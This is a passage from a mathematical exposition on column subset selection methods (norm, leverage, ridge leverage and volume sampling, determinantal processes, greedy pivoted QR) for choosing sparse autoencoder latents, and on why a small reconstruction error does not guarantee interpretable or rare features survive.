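|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, by norm | $\sigma_i^2/\lVert Z\rVert_F^2$ | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Two latents, by volume on Z | Probability that direction i is one of the two drawn | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Two latents, by volume on V | 1 for the top two directions, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Process with λ = 5 | $\sigma_i^2/(\sigma_i^2+\lambda)$ | 0.405 | 0.444 |

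A determinantal process and independent selection with the same ridge scores include any single latent with the same probability, but they differ in how often latents appear together. With λ = 5, independent selection includes both overlapping latents 16% of the time, compared with 11% for the determinantal process. Selections in the determinantal process are negatively correlated, and Dereziński and Mahoney attribute the logarithmic factor in leverage sampling to the loss of this correlation.

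### Greedy selection

Many practical methods are deterministic. Pivoted QR, a standard matrix factorization, repeatedly takes the column with the most remaining energy. It is the deterministic counterpart of adaptive sampling with one latent per round, and it handles copies equally well. In the example with 100 copies of one column and 900 of another, it picks one of each in its first two choices.

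However, Cortinovis and Kressner note that in the worst case, the error factor of this greedy choice can grow exponentially with the number of columns. Ipsen and Saibaba (2026), in *Revisiting Column Subset Selection Through the Lens of Submodularity*, offer an explanation for its good performance in practice. Pivoted QR greedily maximises the volume, because the column with the most remaining energy increases the volume most. They show that the logarithm of the volume is submodular: adding a column to a set increases the log-volume no more than adding it to a subset of that set. By a classical theorem on greedy algorithms, the log-volume of the chosen columns is then within 37% of the maximum, provided that the columns are independent and the singular values are large enough.

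This guarantee is weak for the volume itself. If the largest possible volume is $10^{100}$, the greedy choice could have a volume of only $10^{63}$. The theorem also doesn't bound the projection error. Finding the set with the largest volume is NP-hard, even though sampling sets in proportion to their squared volume takes polynomial time.

*Subset selection for matrices by volume sampling* (Kozyrev and Osinsky, 2026) gives an example in which a different greedy rule fails. The goal is to choose columns that can reproduce all the others with small weights. Take r + 1 unit vectors in r dimensions, with r of them in a narrow cone around the last one, and choose r. If the greedy rule picks the central vector first, it cannot remove that vector later. As the cone narrows, the sum of squared entries in the pseudoinverse of the selection tends to r + 2 times its value for the full set. A rule that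 starts with all the vectors and greedily removes one will drop the central vector, which keeps the factor at or below 2.

Both selections span the whole space, so the projection error is zero either way. They differ when someone uses the selected columns to predict the others from noisy values, because large weights amplify the noise. Kozyrev and Osinsky avoid the failure by first transforming the matrix so that its rows are perpendicular unit vectors.

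Volume sampling can be derandomized without losing its k + 1 guarantee. At each step, the method of Deshpande and Rademacher computes, for every possible next column, the expected error if volume sampling chose the remaining columns, and takes the column with the lowest value. The current expected error is an average of these values, so the lowest is never above it. The final error is therefore at most k + 1 times the best rank-k error.

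For the problem of small weights, Kozyrev and Osinsky developed a derandomized algorithm whose running time is linear in the number of columns, m. Earlier algorithms with the same guarantee took at least quadratic time when selecting a small share of the columns. Choosing c latents using r directions takes on the order of $mcr$ operations in theory, but their implementation uses a simpler multiplication that raises this to $mcr^2$. With 65,536 latents and r = 100, the implementation needs about 7 × 10¹⁰ operations to choose 100 latents, compared with 4 × 10¹¹ for greedy removal. Choosing 1,000 latents takes about 7 × 10¹¹ operations, so the advantage disappears.

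Grigori and Xue address a different practical problem, which is how to add columns to a selection without discarding any. A researcher who has already interpreted 50 latents, for example, may want 50 more that complement them. Their method conditions a determinantal process on the existing set S, which replaces the kernel K with

$$K-K_{:,S}\,K_S^{-1}\,K_{S,:} .$$

Selecting latents in stages subtracts what the existing selection already covers, as adaptive sampling does, but the guarantee weakens with each stage. If the stages add $k_1,\dots,k_t$ columns, the expected squared error is at most $(1+k_1)\cdots(1+k_t)$ times the best error for the final rank. For 100 latents, this factor is 101 if they are chosen all at once, 2,601 in two stages of 50, and $2^{100}$ if they are added one at a time. Adding one at a time makes the factor grow exponentially, as it does for pivoted QR. In experiments,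 selection in stages was about as accurate as selection all at once, so the bound appears to be pessimistic for typical matrices.

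## Which rare features survive each rule

A bound on the total error does not determine whether a rule keeps a particular latent. In the earlier batch of 4,096 tokens, the rare latent fires once, with energy 25. Dropping it increases the projection error by at most 25, about 0.01% of the total energy of 245,760. Whether a rule keeps such a latent depends on what the rule guarantees for single directions.

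### Guarantees for a single direction

A direction here is a unit vector $u$ with one entry per token. The energy of $Z$ along $u$ is $\|u^\top Z\|^2$, which equals $\sigma_i^2$ when $u$ is the singular vector $u_i$. If a latent never fires together with any other, its column lies along its own singular direction, and the energy along that direction equals the latent's energy.

We can estimate the energy along u from c sampled columns by dividing each one by $\sqrt{c\,\pi_j}$, where $\pi_j$ is its probability in each draw. Let C contain the rescaled columns. Desai, Ghashami and Phillips (2015), in *Improved Practical Matrix Sketching with Guarantees*, proved that norm sampling satisfies

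$$\Big|\,\|u^\top C\|^2-\|u^\top Z\|^2\,\Big|\le\epsilon\,\|Z\|_F^2$$

for all directions at once, with 99% probability. Applied to latents, their theorem needs a number of draws proportional to $N/\epsilon^2$, where N is the number of tokens. The factor N is avoidable if a bound on the typical error is enough. The mean squared error of $CC^\top$, added up over all its entries, is at most $\|Z\|_F^4/c$, so $1/\epsilon^2$ draws keep the root-mean-square error within $\epsilon\|Z\|_F^2$. For 6,000 draws this is 1.3% of the total energy, or about 3,170 units in the batch above, which is 127 times the energy of the rare latent.

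For projection, a latent's loss is the part of its column that the selected columns fail to reproduce. The reweighting argument behind the additive bound also applies to each column separately, and it limits the expected loss to $\|Z\|_F^2/c$. With 6,000 draws the limit is 41 units, so a latent with energy 25 could be lost completely without exceeding it. The chance of drawing that latent at least once is 46%.

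Ridge leverage sampling replaces the total energy with the penalty λ, which is again the best rank-k error divided by k. For a direction with energy s, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues amounts to

$$\frac{s-\epsilon\lambda}{1+\epsilon}\;\le\;\|u^\top C\|^2\;\le\;\frac{s+\epsilon\lambda}{1-\epsilon}$$

with on the order of $k\log k/\epsilon^2$ draws. If s is at least λ, the estimate is correct to within a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). For weaker directions, only the additive error of order ελ remains. A direction perpendicular to every sampled column has an estimated energy of zero, so its true energy is at most ελ. It follows that projection loses at most ελ of any latent's energy.

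The size of λ depends on the rest of the matrix. Suppose k = 100 in the same batch and the rare latent never fires with another. If the top 100 directions capture 90% of the energy, λ is 246 and the latent's ridge score is 0.09. If they capture 99%, λ is 24.6 and the score is 0.50, even though the latent's own activations are the same.

McCurdy's threshold rule comes with a guarantee that also covers methods that set the dropped latents to zero. The contribution of a single column to the energy along u is at most $\tau_j^\lambda(s+\lambda)$. If the ridge scores of the dropped latents T sum to less than ε, then

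$$\|u^\top Z_T\|^2<\epsilon\,(s+\lambda) .$$

Setting those latents to zero therefore removes less than 2ε of Z's energy along any direction with s ≥ λ. This holds for any pool that meets the condition, but a large dictionary makes the condition as hard to meet as it was for rank-k scores.

For rank-k leverage, McCurdy notes that the corresponding relative guarantee covers only the top k directions. Under random sampling, a latent that lies almost entirely outside those directions has a score near zero, so it is unlikely to be drawn, but if it is, the rescaling makes its column enormous. Desai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every candidate has at least a fraction β of the total score, though with m latents β cannot exceed 1/m. The number of draws should grow as $1/\beta^2$, which is at least 4.3 billion for 65,536 latents, but their proof mistakenly prints $\beta^2$.

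Full leverage protects every direction, however weak. Dereziński and Mahoney give a sample size on the order of $r\log r$ for a matrix of rank $r$. Norm sampling can also protect every direction, but the sample size it needs grows with the ratio between the largest and smallest squared singular values. If the columns of Z are linearly independent, protecting every direction means keeping every latent. For 65,536 independent latents, $r\log r$ is about 727,000 draws, or about eleven times the size of the dictionary.

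### The share that a determinantal process captures

The determinantal process with penalty λ, again with $L=Z^\top Z/\lambda$, has an exact formula instead of a bound. Let $P_S$ be the projection onto the span of the selected columns. The captured share of a direction u is $u^\top P_S u$, which is 1 if the selected columns reproduce the direction completely and 0 if they are all perpendicular to it. A lemma of Dereziński, Khanna and Mahoney, after rescaling by λ, states that

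$$\mathbb{E}[P_S]=Z\,(Z^\top Z+\lambda I)^{-1}Z^\top ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,[u_i^\top P_S\,u_i]=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda} .$$

The proof uses two facts about determinants. Put $b=Z^\top u$. Adding $bb^\top/\lambda$ to L multiplies the determinant of $L_S$ by $1+u^\top P_S u$, and the determinants of all the submatrices $L_S$ sum to $\det(I+L)$. Therefore

$$\sum_S\det(L_S)\,u^\top P_S\,u=\det\!\big(I+L+\tfrac1\lambda bb^\top\big)-\det(I+L) .$$

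Dividing by $\det(I+L)$ turns the left side into the expected captured share and the right side into $u^\top Z(Z^\top Z+\lambda I)^{-1}Z^\top u$. In a related result, Dereziński and Mahoney state that least-squares solutions computed from these random subsets average to the ridge regression solution for the full data.

On average, the process thus captures half of a direction with energy λ, 91% of one with energy 10λ and 9% of one with energy λ/10. Applied to a latent's column, the formula gives an expected loss of $\lambda\,\tau_j^\lambda$, the penalty times the latent's ridge score. On average, no latent loses more than λ, but one with energy well below λ loses almost all its energy.

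| Rule | Latents selected | Guarantee for a direction with energy s | Energy one latent can lose under projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm sampling | c draws | Typical error of at most $\lVert Z\rVert_F^2/\sqrt c$ | At most $\lVert Z\rVert_F^2/c$ on average |
| Rank-k leverage, threshold rule | Depends on the scores | Relative guarantee only within the top k directions | Less than $\sigma_{k+1}^2/(1-\epsilon)$ |
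| Ridge leverage sampling | Order $k\log k/\epsilon^2$ | Correct to a factor (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) if s ≥ λ, otherwise an error of order ελ | At most ελ, with high probability |
| Full leverage sampling | Order $r\log r/\epsilon^2$ | Correct to a factor close to 1 for every s | None, with high probability |
| Determinantal process | Sum of ridge scores, on average | Expected captured share is exactly s/(s + λ) | $\lambda\tau_j^\lambda$ on average |

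How often a latent fires does not appear in any of these guarantees. Analysing a longer text does not help a rare, weak latent, because its energy, the total energy and λ all grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

### When norm and ridge leverage choose the same latents

A latent's ridge score depends on how well the other latents can stand in for it. Let

$$R_j=\min_w\;\Big\|z^{(j)}-\sum_{i\ne j}w_i\,z^{(i)}\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j}w_i^2 .$$

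This is the energy left over after the other latents have approximated column j, plus a penalty for using large weights. The ridge score is then exactly

$$\tau_j^\lambda=\frac{R_j}{R_j+\lambda} .$$

Ranking by ridge score is therefore the same as ranking by $R_j$. Since the weights can all be zero, $R_j$ never exceeds the energy $E_j$. For perpendicular columns it equals $E_j$, which gives the earlier formula $E_j/(E_j+\lambda)$ and the same order as ranking by norm. When the columns are not perpendicular, a rare latent can rank above one with more energy only if other latents can partly replace the higher-energy one, so rarity alone does not raise a latent's leverage.

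Perpendicular columns are more than statistical independence provides. Activations are never negative, so two columns are perpendicular only if the latents never fire together, whereas independent latents sometimes coincide by chance. On a long text, this overlap comes entirely from the latents' average activations. Apart from a small correction, the ridge score of an independent latent is

$$\tau_j^\lambda\approx\frac{V_j}{V_j+\lambda},\qquad V_j=N\times\text{variance of latent } j .$$

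If every latent has activation 1 whenever it fires, $V_j$ is $Np_j(1-p_j)$ and the energy is $Np_j$. $V_j$, the energy and the correction all increase with the firing frequency $p_j$ up to one half. So as long as no latent fires on more than half of the tokens, ridge leverage and norm select the same top K latents.

Oozeer and colleagues replaced ridge leverage with norms to save computation. In this setting, both rules select the same pool because both drop the rarest latents first. If latents differ in strength, both drop those with the least energy first. The exception is a very frequent latent with nearly constant activation, which has low variance and can therefore rank lower by ridge leverage.

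Random selection can keep rare latents, but giving them a substantial chance requires a large pool. If we lower λ until the weakest of m uncorrelated latents has a ridge score of 1/2, every other latent has a score of at least 1/2. A process that includes each latent with probability equal to its score then keeps at least m/2 latents on average.

### Eight columns, with and without copies

A small example shows how low energy differs from redundancy. In case A, Z has four columns of energy 100 and four rare columns of energy 1, all mutually perpendicular. In case B, the four large columns are identical, and the rare columns are still perpendicular to them and to each other. The total energy is 404 in both cases, and the rare columns hold about 1% of it.

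| | A: a large column | A: a rare column | B: a copy | B: a rare column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Chance of appearing in six norm draws | 82% | 1.5% | 82% | 1.5% |
| Ridge score, λ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chance of appearing in a volume sample of four | 96% | 3.6% | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of appearing in a volume sample of six | 99% | 51% | Not possible | Not possible |

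Norm sampling treats the two cases identically because the norms are the same. In case A, six draws pick some large columns repeatedly and miss each large column with probability 18%, which brings the expected error to about 77. Volume sampling never repeats a column, and its expected error with six columns is 4.6. The simplest rule, taking the top six columns by norm, does best here. It selects the four large columns and two of the rare ones, and its error of 2 is the lowest possible at rank 6. The top six by ridge leverage are the same, apart from how the rule breaks ties among the rare columns.

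The determinantal process with λ = 1 selects 5.96 columns on average in case A. The columns are perpendicular, so the kernel is diagonal. As Dereziński and Mahoney explain, the process then selects each column independently with its own probability, so avoiding redundancy has no effect on the selection. A rare column is selected with probability 1/2 because its energy equals λ.

In case B, the top four columns by norm are all copies, so every rare column is lost and the error is 4. Ridge leverage with λ = 1 reverses the ranking. The other three copies can replace any one copy almost completely, so a copy's $R_j$ is 0.33, compared with 1 for a rare column. A pool of exactly four then contains all the rare features but no copies, and its error is 400 out of 404, which is 100 times the error from choosing by norm.

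The reversal also depends on λ, because the copies have higher ridge scores than the rare columns when λ is above 3.03. Cohen and colleagues' penalty is 4 for k = 1, and a top-four ridge selector using it keeps only copies, as a norm selector does. For k = 2 the penalty is 1.5, and the ridge selector keeps only rare columns.

Rank-k leverage changes even more abruptly. At rank 1, each copy scores 1/4 and each rare column scores 0, so a rank-1 sampler can never draw a rare column. At rank 5, the copies still score 1/4, but every rare column scores 1. At ranks 2 through 4, the scores are not unique, because the four rare directions have equal energy and any of them can be among the top k.

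These failures come from ranking columns individually when the task is to choose a set. We need one copy, but once we have it the other three add nothing, and scores computed only once don't account for this. McCurdy's threshold rule preserves the shared pattern by keeping more columns. At λ = 1, its guarantee for projection error requires ε < 1/4, so the rule can drop at most one copy and keeps at least seven of the eight columns.

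Independent ridge sampling has the opposite weakness, since four draws miss all the copies with probability 20%. A volume sample of four columns contains one copy and three rare columns with probability 1,600/1,601, and otherwise contains all four rare columns. Greedy selection by remaining energy always takes one copy and three rare columns. Volume sampling keeps a given rare column about three quarters of the time, as does greedy selection if it breaks ties at random.

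A rule can also keep a pattern without keeping a particular latent. In case B, the determinantal process with λ = 1 captures 99.75% of the copies' shared direction but includes any given copy only a quarter of the time. If the copies have different decoder directions, this guarantee is of little use to a researcher who wants one specific copy. How often leverage matters in practice depends on how many near-copies a trained dictionary contains.

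Latents can also be redundant because they form a hierarchy. Suppose a latent for animals fires exactly when one of four latents for particular animals does, those four never fire together, and all activations are 1. The general latent's column is the sum of the four specific ones and has four times the energy of each. All five have a full leverage score of 0.8. With λ equal to the energy of a specific latent, the general latent has a ridge score of 0.67 and each specific one 0.42. The gap between frequent and rare latents is smaller here in ridge leverage than in energy, but the frequent latent still scores higher for any positive λ.

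### Energies in a synthetic benchmark

To see how unequal energies can be in a realistic setting, we can use the published settings of a benchmark with known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activation vectors of width 768 from 16,384 features. Firing probabilities fall from 0.4 for the most frequent feature to 0.0005 for the rarest, and mean activations fall from 5 to 4. The expected energies per sample at the two ends are

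$$0.4\times5^2=10\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.0005\times4^2=0.008 ,$$

a ratio of 1,250. Frequency accounts for a factor of 800 and activation strength for less than 1.6. The activations also vary around their means, which adds 0.5 to the mean square of a feature on average and lowers the ratio slightly, to about 1,240.

Frequency and mean activation fall together, so ranking features by norm is almost the same as ranking them by frequency. According to the documentation for Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, an average of about 34 features are active per sample, and about 25 of these are among the 4,096 most frequent. A selector that keeps only those 4,096 features drops three quarters of the dictionary but only a fifth to a quarter of the energy.

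Under norm sampling, a 50% chance of drawing the most frequent feature requires 50 to 60 draws, while the same chance of drawing the rarest requires more than 60,000, or about four times the number of features.

Ridge leverage would help if the frequent features were redundant, but the benchmark has little redundancy of the kind in case B. Its feature directions nearly all differ, and no two features are meant to fire identically. The features are slightly correlated, because 10,880 of them belong to trees in which a child fires only when its parent does and siblings never fire together, and there are also weak random correlations. If we ignore these dependencies, giving the rarest feature a ridge score of 1/2 requires a λ of about 0.008 per sample. At that λ, the most frequent feature scores 0.999, and selecting features by ridge probabilities keeps more than 8,192 of them on average.

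This calculation uses the features' true activations, while a trained autoencoder may merge or miss features. It also assumes a long text. Decode Research recommends training with batches of 1,024 samples, and the rarest feature is absent from 60% of such batches. In those batches its column is zero, so its score is zero under every rule that uses the true activations. When the feature does appear, it usually fires once and has energy of about 16, compared with about 10,000 for the most frequent feature. These numbers are consistent with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's observation that very rare features are hard for an autoencoder to learn and that very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss.

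### Selecting tokens instead of latents

Leverage is much more favourable to rare features when the candidates are tokens. Let $z_i$ be the row of Z for token i, which lists the activations of all latents on that token. Its full leverage score is

$$h_i=\max_w\frac{(z_i\,w)^2}{\sum_t(z_t\,w)^2} ,$$

where w assigns a weight to each latent and the sum runs over all tokens. The score is the largest share that token i has in any weighted combination of latents. If some combination is active on only one token, that token has a leverage score of 1, whatever its norm and however weak the activation.

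Choosing w to pick out a single latent j gives $h_i\ge Z_{ij}^2/E_j$. These ratios sum to 1 over the tokens on which the latent fires, so those tokens have a combined leverage of at least 1, whether the latent fires once or on half of the text. Leverage sampling draws each token with probability $h_i/r$, where r is the rank of Z, so each draw has probability at least 1/r of picking a token on which latent j fires.

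With 65,536 latents, r is at most 65,536, and 196,608 draws include at least one example of any given latent with probability at least 95%, even if the latent fires only once in ten million tokens. The same number of uniform draws would include that latent's only token with probability 2%. Norm sampling would do little better. If the token has 60 other active latents with a mean squared activation of 1, and the rare latent has activation 5, the token is about 1.4 times as likely to be drawn as an average one, which raises the probability to 2.8%.

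Uniform sampling has the same problem in the general theory. Dereziński and Mahoney state that the sample size it needs grows with the coherence, which is the largest leverage score divided by the average. A single token with leverage 1 raises the coherence to $N/r$, so the required sample is on the order of $N\log r$, which is more than the whole text.

Whether leverage keeps a rare feature also depends on the matrix used. For the activation vectors X of a model with width 768, the leverage scores of all tokens sum to at most 768, so at most 768 tokens can have a score of 1. Superposition also makes other features overlap with a rare feature's direction. If 60 features are active per token with a mean squared activation of 1, and their directions are close to random, they contribute about 0.08 units of energy per token along any direction. Over a million tokens this is 78,000 units, against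 25 for a feature that fires once with activation 5. That token accounts for only 0.03% of the energy along the feature's direction, less than the average leverage score of 0.08%. Leverage on Z avoids this problem, but only for features that the autoencoder has learned as separate latents.

A researcher could use leverage on Z to collect a small set of tokens with examples of nearly every latent. But leverage does not distinguish meaningful firings from accidental ones, so a latent that fires once because of noise also gives its token a leverage of 1. For a latent that fires once with activation $a$, a ridge penalty $\lambda$ lowers the token's guaranteed minimum leverage from 1 to $a^2/(a^2+\lambda)$, which reduces the influence of weak firings, whether accidental or meaningful.

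## Why a small reconstruction error does not guarantee interpretable features

The bounds for norm, leverage and volume sampling all limit how much of the energy of Z the chosen columns fail to reconstruct. An analyst cares whether the kept latents still describe what the language model represents, and the bounds don't guarantee this. Translating the error in Z into error in the model's activations loosens the bound by a large constant factor, and the latents may not be meaningful even when the activations are reconstructed with zero error.

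### Refitting the decoder

The theorems let the chosen columns rebuild the dropped ones by least squares, whereas a masked autoencoder such as Sampled-SAE sets them to zero. Fitting a new decoder to the kept latents removes this difference. Let $Z_S$ contain the kept columns and let $P=Z_SZ_S^{+}$ be the projection onto their span. The least-squares decoder is $\tilde D=Z_S^{+}ZD$, the new reconstruction is $PZD$, and its error satisfies

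$$\|ZD-PZD\|_F=\|(Z-PZ)D\|_F\;\le\;\sigma_1(D)\,\|Z-PZ\|_F .$$

These norms are unsquared. If we fit the decoder to the activations X themselves, the error is at most this amount plus the autoencoder's original error $\|X-ZD\|_F$.

As before, for directions of length one, $\sigma_1(D)^2$ is at least m/d, which is about 85 for 65,536 latents and d = 768. If ZD and Z have similar total energy, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% of the reconstruction's energy therefore requires a projection error below about 0.12% of the energy of Z.

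The factor of 85 is a worst case that arises only if the unexplained parts of many latents line up along one direction of the activation space. Fitting the new decoder takes one regression and gives the actual error, so nobody has to rely on the worst case.

More seriously, refitting changes what the kept latents do. In the 3 × 3 example, keeping latents 1 and 3 replaces latent 2 with 0.8 times latent 1, so the new direction of latent 1 is $d_1+0.8\,d_2$. If the old directions are perpendicular, the cosine between latent 1's old and new directions is only 0.78. If latent 1 marks the names of courts and latent 2 marks case citations, latent 1 now adds a mixture of both directions whenever a court's name appears.

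A refitted decoder can mix concepts even when the projection error is zero. In the earlier hierarchy, a latent for animals fires exactly when one of four specific latents does, always with activation 1. Suppose the four are for dogs, cats, horses and birds, and we drop the one for dogs. The dog column equals the animal column minus the other three, so the projection error is zero. The refitted decoder adds the dog direction to the animal latent and subtracts it from the latents for cats, horses and birds. Amplifying the cat latent to steer the model then also pushes it away from dogs.

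### Zero error from 5% of the directions

The error measure is almost meaningless when we select decoder directions instead of latents. Any 768 linearly independent directions span a 768-dimensional activation space, so they rebuild every activation vector, and every other decoder direction, with zero error. With 16,384 latents, we can therefore drop 95% of the dictionary and still get zero error. Almost any choice of 768 directions gives this result, so we can't use the error to decide which ones to keep.

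A small least-squares error can depend on coefficients that a sparse autoencoder cannot produce. For example, the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane satisfy $d_3=-d_1-d_2$. If we drop the third, least squares can still reconstruct an input where only feature 3 is active, with activation 1, by giving features 1 and 2 coefficients of −1 each. A sparse autoencoder cannot use that solution because its activations are never negative. Its best reconstruction from $d_1$ and $d_2$ is zero, which loses the whole input. In 768 dimensions, the least-squares code for a typical vector also uses all 768 directions, with both positive and negative coefficients, instead of a few dozen active latents.

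Selecting columns of Z partly avoids this. Each column has one entry per token, so on a long text thousands of columns can be linearly independent even though their decoder directions are not. Dropping a latent then increases the reconstruction error unless other latents can reproduce its activation pattern.

This protection depends on the sparsity rule. The table of raw pre-activations has rank at most 769 for Pythia-160M, so 769 independent columns rebuild all the others exactly. Sampled-SAE scores its latents on that table. With K = 60, its pool reaches 780 latents at ℓ = 13, and nearly any pool of that size or larger, good or bad, would have zero projection error on the table.

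### Several codes for the same activation

Let e be the difference between a token's true feature activations and the ones an autoencoder reports, and suppose that the decoder has the correct directions. The error in the features is $\|e\|^2$, while the error in the reconstruction is $\|eD\|^2$. The difference,

$$\|eD\|^2-\|e\|^2=e\,(DD^{\top}-I)\,e^{\top},$$

is the gap that Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive between the loss that training minimises and the loss that interpretability needs. With 16,384 latents and 768 dimensions, at least 15,616 dimensions of possible errors e satisfy eD = 0 and leave no trace in the reconstruction.

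One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. The first lies along the first axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). An encoder that projects this vector onto the true feature directions and sets negative values to zero outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is exact, even though the encoder gives the strongest feature a fifth of its true strength and misses the third entirely.

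An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations exactly without learning any features. For example, a plain ReLU autoencoder with 1,536 latents can reconstruct every activation of Pythia-160M by using two latents for each coordinate of the activation vector, one for the positive part and one for the negative part. These latents only copy the coordinates, split by sign.

The same construction is a counterexample to one of Cui and colleagues' theorems. The theorem states that, without a sparsity penalty, reading along the true directions is optimal whenever there are at least as many latents as features and the directions form polygons. But with three features 120 degrees apart and four latents, the coordinate code has zero loss, while reading along the true directions makes an error whenever exactly two features are active. Cui and colleagues' examples of shrinking and vanishing don't depend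 on the theorem.

Cui and colleagues propose weighting the coordinates of the activation vector in the training loss, giving less weight to those that mix many features. This replaces $DD^{\top}$ with $D\Gamma^2D^{\top}$, where Γ is a diagonal matrix of weights. On Pythia-160M, the weighted loss raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the 12 layers. But the weighted matrix still has rank at most d, so errors in at least m − d dimensions have no effect on the weighted reconstruction error, whatever the weights.

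A sparsity rule excludes the coordinate code, which uses up to 768 latents per token, but more than one exact code can still satisfy it. For example, with latent directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the vector (2, 1) equals twice the first plus the second, and also the first plus √2 times the third. Both codes are non-negative and use two latents. If the encoder uses the second code, latent 2 gets no energy on such tokens, so a norm filter may drop it.

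Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version. For at least one dictionary, every accurate, continuous, sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on a nonzero fraction of inputs. Two training runs can therefore learn the same dictionary D but different activations Z, so any selection rule that uses activations could keep different latents in each run.

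### Energy and meaning

Suppose a batch has 5,983 latents. The columns of the 5,000 frequent latents span only 100 dimensions and hold 221,185 units of energy. The other 983 latents are rare. Each fires once with activation 5, so its column holds 25 units, and that column is perpendicular to all the others. Together, the rare latents hold 24,575 units, or 10% of the total. Each of the 100 frequent directions holds more than 25 units.

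The best rank-100 approximation drops all 983 rare latents, and its error is 24,575. A selection that keeps only frequent latents can match that error. The error bounds for all three rules allow this outcome. A bound with a factor of 1 + ε cannot exclude it, however small ε is, because the error is already the lowest possible at that rank. The table shows what happens when each rule selects 1,000 columns.

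| Rule | Bound on the error for k = 100 | Rare latents kept, of 983 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm sampling | 49,151 on average | About 95 on average |
| Rank-100 leverage sampling | (1 + ε) × 24,575 | None |
| Volume sampling | About 27,300 on average | At least 900 |

Leverage and volume sampling have similar error bounds but opposite effects on the rare latents. Volume sampling keeps at least 900 rare latents, because any set with more than 100 frequent latents has zero volume. Every rare latent has a rank-100 leverage score of zero, so leverage sampling never picks one.

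An obvious reply is to change the matrix so that its energy reflects what the analyst cares about. If we multiply column j by a nonzero weight $w_j$, the chosen columns span the same space as before, and the projection error becomes

$$\sum_j w_j^2\,r_j ,$$

where $r_j$ is the part of latent j's energy that the selection fails to rebuild. All the theorems apply to the weighted matrix. Dividing each column by its own length makes every latent count equally.

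In the example, equal weights raise the rare latents' share of the total energy from 10% to 16%, because they are 983 of 5,983 columns. Norm sampling becomes uniform and keeps about 151 of them. But if each frequent direction still has more than one unit of energy after reweighting, the best rank-100 approximation still drops every rare latent. Equal weights also promote latents that fire once by accident. Larger weights could protect particular latents, but only if someone already knows which ones matter.

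Weighting tokens requires less knowledge. An analyst who wants to study legal text can multiply the squared errors on legal tokens by 100. In the earlier batch with 245,760 units of energy, applying this weight to the single token on which a rare latent fires raises the latent's share from 0.01% to about 1%. The weight scales the other 60 latents active on that token by the same factor, along with any noise.

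### Rebuilt activations and changing pools

Even when the projection error is small, a rebuilt latent can be strongest on different tokens than the original, which misleads anyone who interprets it by its top examples. In the 3 × 3 example, latent 2 has activations (1, 2, 0) and is strongest on the second token. Its substitute, 0.8 times latent 1, has activations (1.6, 0.8, 0) and is strongest on the first. Least squares can also give a rebuilt latent small positive or negative values on thousands of tokens where the original was zero.

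The kept latents do not have this problem, because their columns of Z stay sparse when only the decoder changes. But if the pool changes with every batch and the decoder is refitted each time, a latent's direction depends on which other latents are in the pool.

A close fit can also be uninformative. The largest Sampled-SAE pool has 6,000 latents, and a batch has 4,096 tokens. If the kept columns span all 4,096 dimensions, least squares fits any target exactly, including random noise.

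One can fix both problems by choosing a single pool from a text with far more tokens than latents, fitting one decoder, and measuring the error on other text.

### Sparse linear encoders

There is one kind of autoencoder for which column selection gives a complete guarantee. In *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA*, Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis study encoders that multiply the activation vectors X by a matrix H with d rows and k columns, where k is less than d. Each column of H defines one feature and may have at most r nonzero entries, so each feature depends on at most r of the original coordinates. They define the loss of an encoder with the best possible decoder already in place:

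$$\ell(H,X)=\min_{G}\|X-XHG\|_F^2 .$$

The refitting that separates the theorems from Sampled-SAE is therefore part of the problem from the start. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose r columns of X, forming a matrix C.
2. Find the best rank-k approximation of X whose columns lie in the span of C.
3. Write that approximation as C times an r × k matrix times a decoder, and place the rows of the r × k matrix in the rows of H that belong to the chosen coordinates.

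The loss is at most the error from step 2. With a good random method for choosing the columns, and r > 5k, the expected loss is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{5k}{r-5k}\right)\|X-X_k\|_F^2 .$$

For k = 10 features, 150 coordinates give a factor of 1.5 and 550 give 1.1. They also prove that for some matrices, the k features must together use at least k/ε coordinates to achieve a factor of 1 + ε, so the algorithm is optimal up to a constant. For a factor of 1.1, this lower bound is 100 coordinates.

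This encoder lacks the properties that make a sparse autoencoder useful for a language model. It is linear and has fewer features than dimensions, so it cannot separate features in superposition. Its features can also be active on every token. Each feature depends on only a few coordinates, but this makes it easy to interpret only if each coordinate has a clear meaning, as genes or share prices do.

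But the theorem holds for any matrix, so one could apply it to Z instead of X to combine latents into k broader features with a provable error bound. For k = 100 and a factor of 1.5, this would need 1,500 latents, and each of the 100 features could use all of them, with positive and negative weights. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis also give a version that builds features one at a time. This can make each feature sparser, but it weakens the guarantee by a factor that grows with log k.

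### Conditions for recovering the true features

Other theory assumes that the activations really are sparse combinations of true features, and gives conditions under which those features can be found. A guarantee of finding them would answer the analyst's question directly because it is about the features themselves, but it needs assumptions that error bounds do not.

Determining which concepts are real requires assumptions that restrict the allowed explanations of the data. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example with two observable states, u and v, that each occur half of the time. In one explanation, concept a is present three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept b is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. In another, one concept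 always produces u and another always produces v. An observed v is equally likely to come from a or b under the first explanation, while its source is certain under the second. Both explanations produce the same data, so more data cannot settle which concepts are real.

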